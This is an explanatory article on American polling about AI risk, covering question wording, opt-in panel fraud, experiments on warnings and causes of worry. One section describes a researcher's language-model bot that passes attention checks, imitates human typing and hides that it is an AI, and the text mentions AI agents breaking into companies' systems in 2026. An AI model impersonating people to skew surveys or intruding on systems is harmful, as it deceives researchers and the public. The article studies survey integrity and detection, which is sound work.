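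AI ranks below other threats when surveys ask people to choose the most likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause, and 4 per cent named AI, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes, and the leading answers were nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34 per cent) and a pandemic (26 per cent). Both surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026, which could have moved AI up the list. They also don't measure how worried people are about AI, since a person can be seriously worried about it and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

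The 2023 results are also logically odd. Before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the survey, 66 per cent of the same sample were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, so the general worry should be at least as common as the specific one.

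YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine. The label fits YouGov's result only loosely, because being concerned about something is different from thinking it probable, and people can worry more about a danger that governments could prevent than about the fact that no species lasts for ever. Even so, naming AI probably raises the number of people who say they are concerned.

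A similar pattern appeared in 2026. In March, YouGov asked how concerned people were that *a technology* would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Forty-one per cent were concerned and 45 per cent were not. Weeks later, 45 per cent were concerned about AI, just one such technology. The four-point difference could be due to chance, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI question measures a fear of AI in particular. If it did, the broader question should have produced a figure well above 45 per cent, because it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, unless people take "a technology" to mean computers.

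### Asking for a number

Even when people give a numerical probability instead of choosing words such as "likely" or "moderate", their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an experiment that asked college-educated members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was a few per cent among those who answered with a percentage, but below one in a million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of some rare events.

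The two groups can't really have held such different beliefs. The most likely explanation is that people who think a risk is negligible answer 1 or 2 per cent because those are the smallest numbers they normally use, whereas people thinking in terms of lottery odds have much smaller numbers available. Most people have probably never estimated the chance of extinction, so they rely on the answer format for guidance. The public's average "p(doom)" is therefore of little use, and a well-defined question in words, repeated over time, is probably more informative.

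### What AI researchers expect

Researchers have thought about the subject for longer, but their answers also vary with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent in one group gave a 5 per cent probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In another group, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but AI researchers too apparently find a specific story more convincing.

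Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The researchers also answered three years ago, long before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

A 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues suggests that more discussion would not resolve disagreement about the risk. Experts on AI risk and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events) spent months exchanging arguments about extinction. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent.

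Whether the public seems more worried than AI researchers depends on the question. The 27 per cent of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely seem far more pessimistic than most AI researchers, if "likely" means more than an even chance. But a researcher who gives the median answer of 5 per cent could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, as only 38 per cent of the public did.

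## Can the samples behind these polls be trusted?

The samples are mostly trustworthy for measuring widely held opinions. Polls using random samples and polls using opt-in panels both show that more Americans are negative than positive about AI. Sampling problems matter more for rare beliefs, for small groups such as young adults, and for panels whose owners do little to check who is answering.

### How an opt-in panel goes wrong

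Panel companies recruit people through banner advertisements, social media and similar channels, so they miss people who aren't online much or wouldn't fill in questionnaires for a small reward.

Some of the people who do join answer dishonestly or without reading the questions. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024) calls them "bogus respondents". In February 2022, researchers asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic, although the true share rounds to zero. Some respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions, though Pew isn't sure of the reason. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not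 Bots* describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys, with Facebook posts offering worker identification numbers for sale.

Weighting doesn't remove these people, because the pollster weights them by the age, sex and race they claim. A fraudulent respondent who claims to be 25 counts as a 25-year-old, and counts for more if the sample has too few young people. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey on AI, the weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, so one person's answers could count almost 100 times as much as another's.

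The best-known failure came in December 2023, when an opt-in poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The figure made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). A month later Pew put the same question to 5,140 adults on its randomly recruited panel, and 3 per cent of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The opt-in poll also found that 48 per cent of young adults opposed abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23 per cent in Pew's.

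A simple formula shows how many bogus respondents this would take:

reported share = (1 − b) × t + b × a

Here *b* is the share of respondents who are bogus, *t* is the share of sincere respondents who give an answer, and *a* is the share of bogus ones who give it. If *t* is 3 per cent, a reported 20 per cent requires *b* to be about 18 per cent even if every bogus respondent gave that answer, and 36 per cent if half of them did. The abortion result requires *b* to be at least 32 per cent. These are large shares of bogus respondents among those counted as young, so the sincere young people on the panel may have been unusual as well.

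### What such errors do to questions about AI

Suppose that 5 per cent of a sample is bogus. The distortion depends on how common the belief is among everybody else:

| Share among sincere respondents | Reported share if half of bogus respondents agree | Reported share if all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 45% | 45% | 48% |

YouGov's finding that 45 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race would therefore still be roughly right even if a fair number of respondents had answered dishonestly. The survey's rarest answers may be less reliable. 3 per cent trusted military AI more than military leaders with decisions about deadly force, and 7 per cent said that some AI systems were already conscious. Either group could consist largely of people clicking at random.

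Age differences need similar care. Twelve per cent of YouGov's respondents under 30 trusted AI "a great deal" to make ethical decisions, compared with almost nobody over 65. Young people may really be more trusting, but bogus respondents who claim to be young would produce the same pattern. Pollsters should put the question to a random sample before anyone treats the difference as real.

### The case for good opt-in panels

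Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* objects to the conclusions that many people drew from the Holocaust poll. There is a good case against dismissing opt-in polls altogether. Pew itself accepts that they can perform about as well as traditional methods in election polling, where pollsters can check their results against the vote.

Companies can also vet their panels. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes verifying phone numbers, matching people to voter files and limiting how many surveys each person takes. Verasight sells access to its panel, so it has an interest in making the panel sound secure. The pollster for Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* checked opt-in respondents against a voter file.

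The two methods give fairly similar results on common opinions about AI, such as the belief that it will reduce the number of American jobs. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison of surveys because they can be badly biased. Excluding them is sensible when estimating how many people hold a view, but doing so when studying trends would discard the longest series on extinction, which can still be informative if the panel's errors stay about the same from year to year.

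### Answers written by AI

The samples behind these polls may change, because software can now fill in questionnaires convincingly. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built and tested an AI respondent. He described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), a paper in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

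One part of the program reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey, Westwood gave the model an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, along with a memory of its earlier answers. A prompt of about 500 words told it to answer as that person would, but gave no guidance on particular questions.

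Westwood tested the model on 20 attention checks, questions that pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. He ran each one 300 times, with a new invented persona each time, and the model made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that would have revealed it was not human, such as reciting the US Constitution. When he added an instruction to favour the Republican Party, the Republican share on a question about the 2028 election rose from 38 to 97 per cent.

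Faking a completed survey cost about five cents, and a typical survey pays $1.50, so fraudsters have a motive. Political manipulation could be cheap too. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

Few questions about AI are that close. If a share *p* of *n* real people give an answer, the number of fakes needed to raise it to *q* is

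fakes = n × (q − p) / (1 − q)

Raising YouGov's figure from 45 to 50 per cent would have taken about 110 fake respondents on top of the 1,099 real ones. An organiser could still afford that, but would need 110 accounts that YouGov had both accepted and selected for that survey.

Westwood didn't test that step. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing a single questionnaire is much easier than staying on a panel that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over months. PNAS rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. The objection is still sound, because Westwood showed what a program can do but didn't measure how many such programs are answering surveys.

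### How common are AI respondents?

Two studies from 2026 tried to count AI agents among survey respondents and got very different results. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and in no more than 1 per cent elsewhere. Even the agents they detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did, and panels that recruit and manage their own members did best.

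Prolific paid for that study and built the detector it tested. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems completed in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. A perfect score against known agents is also weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

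The other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI agents, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. The tests wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of people whom the researchers had watched in person. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for that error lowers the range to roughly 4 to 40 per cent. Even that could be too high, since someone rushing through surveys at home may fail more often than someone sitting in front of a researcher.

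The studies used different tests, and perhaps different platforms, so they can't settle the matter. Both found that the choice of platform matters enormously. *The Bots Have Arrived*, from the panel company CloudResearch, gives a third estimate, that fully autonomous agents made up less than 0.1% of the company's traffic. These low figures may not last. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

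Real people also use chatbots to help them answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that Veselovsky and colleagues found up to 24 per cent of participants did so on one online task, even after researchers asked them not to. This is mainly a problem for written answers. Most polls about AI are less exposed because they ask people to tick boxes, which is quicker than consulting a chatbot.

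Researchers are working on countermeasures. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that its developers used to analyse the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* proposes questions that exploit weaknesses in how AI models process images, though these questions may stop working when the models improve. Identity checks would stay useful for longer, but they reduce respondents' privacy, and a verified person can still have an AI agent complete the survey.

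Westwood recommends demanding more information from panel companies and, for important research, returning to methods such as recruiting people by postal address. He thinks address-based samples are probably immune to this kind of attack, because nobody can sign up a thousand invented people for a panel that chooses whom to invite.

### Simulated respondents

Some companies sell "samples" generated by a language model instead of collected from people. The model receives a description, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio, and predicts how that person would answer. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the practice for the American Association for Public Opinion Research in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. They consider it useful for finding faults in a draft questionnaire but very risky as a replacement for human respondents.

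Tests of using language models to simulate survey respondents have given mixed results. Argyle and colleagues found detailed similarities between human and simulated answers in 2023. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated people's answers varied much less than real people's, and that the results depended heavily on the prompt and the version of the model. When von der Heyde and colleagues simulated German voters in the 2017 election, the model overestimated support for the Green and Left parties. Park and colleagues got better results by giving the model transcripts of long interviews with the people it was simulating, but that requires interviewing real people first.

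Simulation seems especially unsuited to tracking worry about AI. A model trained on text written before September 2026 has no information about how Americans reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation unless someone adds new data from real people. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues want pollsters to disclose how many people answered, which would at least let readers identify fully simulated polls.

### Telephone or web

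Whether people answer by telephone or online can affect what they say. On the telephone, they may give the interviewer the answer that sounds more respectable, and they have to remember the options that web surveys show on the screen. Of the five surveys that Roser compared, only Quinnipiac's was done by telephone.

The polling method doesn't seem to cause the pessimism, since Ipsos found about as many negative answers online as Quinnipiac did by telephone. But it may affect how strongly people express themselves. To find out, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and ask one half by telephone and the other half online, using the same question.

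### Who paid for the poll

Campaign groups and companies commission polls partly to publicise the results. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, paid for one in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports only that the firm selected 2,000 adults at random and questioned them by text message and panel, without explaining how it selected them. Its 2.2-point margin of error is the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it makes no allowance for weighting.

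In the survey behind Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents read long descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before giving their opinions. The descriptions mentioned arguments on both sides, and the questions covered benefits, such as curing diseases, as well as risks. Sixty-four per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe.

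Two months earlier, the commercial pollster Verasight had found slightly more support. In its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place, 16 per cent opposed it and 17 per cent were unsure. That condition is easier to meet than proof of safety, and Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, without mentioning any who disagreed. The comparison shows no sign that the Institute's funding inflated the result.

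Wording had a much larger effect in three polls from November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. TechNet, a network of technology executives, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to run its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank critical of the proposal, used YouGov for *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*. YouGov also asked its own question in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025).

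| Poll | What respondents considered | National policy, or blocking the states | Opposite answer | Unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| YouGov | The federal government blocking state AI laws | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Congress blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

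An industry lobbyist and an opponent of the proposal could each cite a poll from the same month showing a large majority on their side. TechNet's question made a single policy sound tidy and didn't mention that states would lose a power. The Institute for Family Studies' question mentioned the military spending bill, which gave people a second reason to object. The last two polls used the same company's panel, so the difference between their results is probably due more to the questions than to the samples, although one poll covered voters and the other all adults.

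TechNet then repeated its question at the end of the survey, after respondents had read a series of statements about competition with China and the burden on small companies, almost all of them favouring a national policy. Support rose from 71 to 75 per cent, and TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) announced the higher figure. Most of that support existed before respondents read the statements, though the question had no "not sure" option, which would have reduced it.

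A sponsor with a cause can still poll carefully. The AI Policy Institute, whose sister organisation lobbies for AI legislation, published the full wording and results of its June 2026 survey. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also tested whether voters' preferences stayed the same when the questions changed.

### Opinions that people haven't formed

Many people say they are unsure when pollsters offer that option, and many of them would have picked a side without it. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 30 per cent were unsure about blocking state laws, and 46 per cent didn't know whether humans could ever tell that an AI system was conscious. Napolitan News Service (2026) found 23 per cent unsure whether too little regulation was a bigger risk than too much.

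Poll answers can also be less settled than they look. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on the issues pollsters raise, after finding that respondents gave different answers to the same question from one interview to the next.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys of 2026 allow a rough check for AI, because 1,241 people answered both, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed. But if individuals had been perfectly consistent, following the same people would have removed nearly all the uncertainty about the change, and it only reduced the margin from 4.8 points to 3.7. If *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, then approximately

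1 − r = (3.7 / 4.8)² ≈ 0.59

which makes *r* about 0.4. With around 41 per cent negative each time, that correlation implies that almost three in ten people moved into or out of the negative group. If everybody had answered at random the second time, nearly half would have. About a third of those who were negative in winter gave another answer by summer, though many may have moved only as far as the middle option.

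A national figure can stay stable while many individuals change their answers. Changes in each direction roughly cancelled out, which is why the total can be trustworthy even when a single person's answer isn't. For the same reason, the 41 per cent who are negative shouldn't be read as a fixed bloc of opponents.

### What makes a figure reliable

A figure about opinion on AI deserves more trust when it has:

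- **A random sample.** This matters most for rare beliefs and for young adults.
- **Published wording.** Readers need the answer options and the earlier questions too, as TechNet's poll illustrates.
- **A repeated question.** A single poll can't show that worry is rising.
- **Balanced options.** People should be able to take either side, or say they aren't sure, without first reading one side's case.
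- **A comparison issue.** Asking about nuclear war or the cost of living in the same way shows whether a number is high for AI or high for everything.

Pew's question about concern and excitement does well on the first four but lacks a comparison. YouGov's extinction question has the longest record, but it relies on an opt-in panel, and YouGov has only sometimes asked about other threats alongside it.

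## What makes people more worried about AI?

Randomised experiments have shown that warnings about AI make people more worried about the danger described, at least for a few minutes after reading them, but have established little else. The evidence for the other likely causes (more capable systems, incidents, personal use, distrust and fear for jobs) is correlational. Worry rose in the same months as one of these changed, or is higher in one group than in another.

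Age, sex and similar traits explain surprisingly little of the difference in how much people worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, used a regression to test how well demographic traits together predict concern about AI, and found that they accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation. Some of the other 92 per cent must be noise from careless answers, but much of it could come from what people have read, tried or come to distrust.

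### September 2026 as a test

If warnings greatly increase worry, worry should have risen sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the chief executives called for a slowdown. Both events were prominent news. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown.

That month, three pollsters repeated a question they had asked earlier in the year. Labow also reported a looser comparison between two pollsters. YouGov asked in late May whether AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC asked almost the same question in late September.

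| Question | Before | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) | +3 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% | −2 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% (31 March–2 April) | About 50% (estimate) | About +5 |
| YouGov, then AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 64% (24–28 September) | −1 |

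Reuters published a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was the same, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. The "new high" in the headline is accurate, but even if opinion hasn't changed, the latest of, say, six readings has a one-in-six chance of being the highest.

The Quinnipiac University Poll described its result as "little changed". If its September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 adults, and weighting reduced precision as much as in its July poll, the margin of error on the change is between 4 and 5 points. Quinnipiac's figures are therefore consistent with a rise of about three points, but not with one of ten.

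The fourth row compares two pollsters with different methods, and YouGov got 71 per cent with a similar question three weeks before it got 65 per cent, so differences of a few points are not meaningful here. The row still shows that about two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast months before Coxon resigned.

Answers to the extinction question may have changed more. The September total is an estimate from the figures for liberals and conservatives, and a five-point rise is about the margin of error. Nearly all the change since 2023 was among liberals, although conservatives could watch Coxon on Fox. If the warnings had worked simply by informing the people who heard them, conservatives should have become more worried too. Other signals, including the president calling the danger a hoax, probably affected how people took the news.

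YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. Roughly four in ten respondents called AI's risks very serious, including 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Rising concern is compatible with Quinnipiac's flat result, because someone who already expected more harm than good can come to see the risks as very serious without changing their answer to Quinnipiac.

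So a large jump in general pessimism is very unlikely, but a small one is quite possible, as is deeper worry among people who were already worried. AP-NORC had finished interviewing within three weeks of Coxon's post, so it is unclear whether any such change lasted.

### Why before-and-after polls can't show the cause

Even a clear rise in September wouldn't have shown that the warnings caused it. What a pollster observes is

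change = effect of the warnings + effect of everything else that happened + sampling error

and a great deal else happened. The 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out at the end of August, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Separating the effect of Coxon's post from that of the break-in is impossible with national totals, because the same people heard about both within a few weeks.

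A control group solves this problem. If some people receive a warning and otherwise similar people don't, then

effect = (change among people who got the warning) − (change among people who didn't)

Suppose worry rises from 40 to 50 per cent in the group given the warning and from 40 to 46 per cent in the group without it. The warning added four points, and the other six would have happened anyway.

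The 31 per cent of Americans who hadn't followed the slowdown story probably differ from the rest in how much they care about AI, which could affect how their views change. Comparing the two groups therefore isn't a reliable way to tell whether hearing about Coxon influenced people. A pollster could have tested this by randomly choosing half of a sample to read Coxon's post before answering.

The same reasoning applies to a result that shows little or no overall effect. If the warnings worried some people while the president's reply reassured about as many others, overall worry would hardly change even though both messages had an effect.

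### What experiments have found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest relevant experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They wanted to test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, a complaint Emily Bender and her co-authors had made about the 2023 open letter.

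Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present harms such as bias, or headlines about its benefits. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the headlines.

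Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than extinction did.

That is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to individual readers. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and attention to superintelligence leaves less for problems like biased hiring software. The experiments also measured people's reactions right after they read some headlines, so they can't show how long the extra concern lasts or what effect months of coverage would have.

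A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), examined a more intensive kind of persuasion by surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

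Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

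Most people didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine moved up and six moved down, and Kestin and Soares express the strength of this result as a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the split would be if each change had a 29-in-35 chance of being upward with how probable it would be if up and down were equally likely:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the upward shift, but the ratio doesn't explain why people moved. There was no control group, though that matters less here than in a national poll, because little else can have happened to the audience in about an hour. It is harder to tell which part of the evening had the effect. Some people may have found the argument convincing, while others may have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour with its author, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove.

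People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimate. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 60 per cent raised it and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are far too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

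It isn't safe to infer that a national audience would move even further, although most Americans are presumably closer to the newcomers. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate beforehand was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote both the book and the study.

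People are less receptive when they see the same claim without context. In a poll in late May 2026, YouGov showed respondents five statements about AI without naming their sources. Only 22 per cent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, and 50 per cent disagreed. A prediction by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will make possible things that are unimaginable today won agreement from 65 per cent.

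Adding the names for a random half of the sample would have tested whether people's responses depend on who is speaking. Much of the argument about September is about this question. Coxon's post contained little that Yudkowsky hadn't been saying for years, so any effect it had may have come from Coxon having just left Anthropic. Neither the Zurich experiments nor the Harvard study tested whether the speaker's identity makes a difference.

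### More capable systems, and incidents

The main evidence that more capable AI makes people more worried is the jump in concern that Pew recorded between late 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT was spreading during that period, but extinction warnings were also in the news.

Later polling counts against a simple link between AI progress and public worry. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, yet Pew's measure of concern stayed flat, and the share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell by nine points. If better systems make people worry, they must do so only when people notice the improvement or feel that it threatens something they care about.

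In late May 2026, 43 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21 per cent said it was about the same and 17 per cent said it was better. Adults under 45 rated AI's abilities more highly than older people did. They were also more hopeful, with 45 per cent expecting AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 31 per cent of people aged 45 and over. This comparison doesn't suggest that people who are more impressed by AI are more afraid of it, but it isn't conclusive, because the two age groups also differ in many other ways.

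The effect of the summer 2026 break-ins on public worry is even harder to assess, because most people heard about the incidents and the warnings together. The break-ins gave the warnings a concrete example, and Dario Amodei cited the largest one as a reason to slow down. An experiment could separate the effects by giving one group an account of the Hugging Face break-in, another an expert's estimate of the risk, and a third neither.

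### Does using AI make people less worried?

People who use AI tend to be more optimistic about it. In June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly told YouGov that it would have positive effects on society. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 62 per cent of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected negative effects, compared with 47 per cent of all adults.

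A rough calculation gives the figure for users. A month earlier, YouGov (2026) had found that 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 23 per cent used it regularly. If about 61 per cent of the non-users were negative, then the negative share among everybody who had ever used AI was

(47 − 0.37 × 61) / 0.63 ≈ 39 per cent

The gap of more than 20 points is large, but 39 per cent of users still view AI negatively. The result also depends on who counts as a user. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that only 16 per cent never used AI, which would put the negative share among users at about 44 per cent.

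Trying AI sometimes reassures people. A man in his fifties or older told YouGov that he had been using Google's Gemini "as a kind of therapy" after his wife's death and had been very pleasantly surprised. But people who like the idea of AI are also more likely to try it, and that alone would make users less worried than non-users. To find out how using AI affects worry, researchers would have to give a random group of non-users a reason to start.

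Frequent AI users, however, have been more worried than non-users about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Frequent users at that time were early adopters, who had probably also read more about the risks. Non-users were also less concerned about some of the other threats on YouGov's list, so part of the difference may have had nothing to do with AI.

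If users are less negative about AI's effects, growing use should have made the country more optimistic. Instead, use and pessimism have grown together, as the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's release of March 2026 pointed out. The arithmetic allows this. If *u* is the share of people who use AI, *a* the negative share among users and *b* the negative share among everybody else, then

national negative share = u × a + (1 − u) × b

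The table uses invented figures to show what can happen when use rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

| Situation | Use AI | Negative among users | Negative among non-users | Negative overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| New users come to think like old users | 60% | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| New users keep their old opinions | 60% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Both groups also become more negative | 60% | 45% | 65% | 53% |

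In the third row, nobody has changed their mind. Users as a group are more negative only because sceptics have started using AI, as one would expect when employers begin to require it. In the last row, users are still 20 points less negative than non-users, and the country as a whole is more negative than before.

Something like the last row probably happened between 2025 and 2026. Using AI may have made some people less worried, but other influences increased worry by more. People can also find AI useful and dread its effects on everybody else, as when they tell pollsters that it will be worse for society than for them.

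### Distrust of companies and government

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 24 per cent had a lot of or some trust in them, 29 per cent had not so much and 45 per cent had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent thought the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When an automated interviewer asked Americans about AI, 32 per cent brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included worries about the profit motive, according to YouGov.

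Many Americans also doubt that politicians will handle AI well. Labow reports that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Research on how people judge risk gives good reason to think that distrust adds to fear. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. They tended to judge a hazard as riskier when it seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and imposed on them by others. People who think nobody trustworthy is in charge of AI are likely to see it that way. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told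 the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Worry about AI has also risen as trust has fallen. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell in the same year that more people came to think AI does more harm than good. In the years before, trust had been rising and the share of people who saw more harm than good had been falling.

These findings don't show whether distrust or worry comes first. People who distrust AI companies may worry more about AI as a result, or people who have become frightened of AI may blame the companies that make it. A general suspicion of large institutions could also produce both.

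### Fear for jobs

Job loss is the harm most Americans expect, and it stayed prominent even when extinction was in the headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon resigned, described the public as hopeful about scientific advances but concerned that AI might take jobs.

Gallup's surveys allow a check on whether job fears explain the wider mood, because the same people answered both questions.

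| Gallup survey | AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 40% |
| 2025 | 73% | 31% |
| 2026 | 79% | 39% |

Between 2025 and 2026 the two figures rose together, by six and eight points, which fits the idea that fear for jobs made opinion of AI worse. But between 2023 and 2025 the share expecting job losses hardly changed, while the share seeing more harm than good fell by nine points, so something other than confidence about employment made people feel better about AI in those years.

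The differences between age groups fit a job-based explanation better. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year. Young adults are also the group whose general concern has kept rising in Pew Research Center surveys. Trouble finding a first job may plausibly have turned many of them against AI, whether or not AI caused it. But the figures would look the same if young people had turned against AI for some other reason and then became more pessimistic about jobs too.

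### Do companies promote fear?

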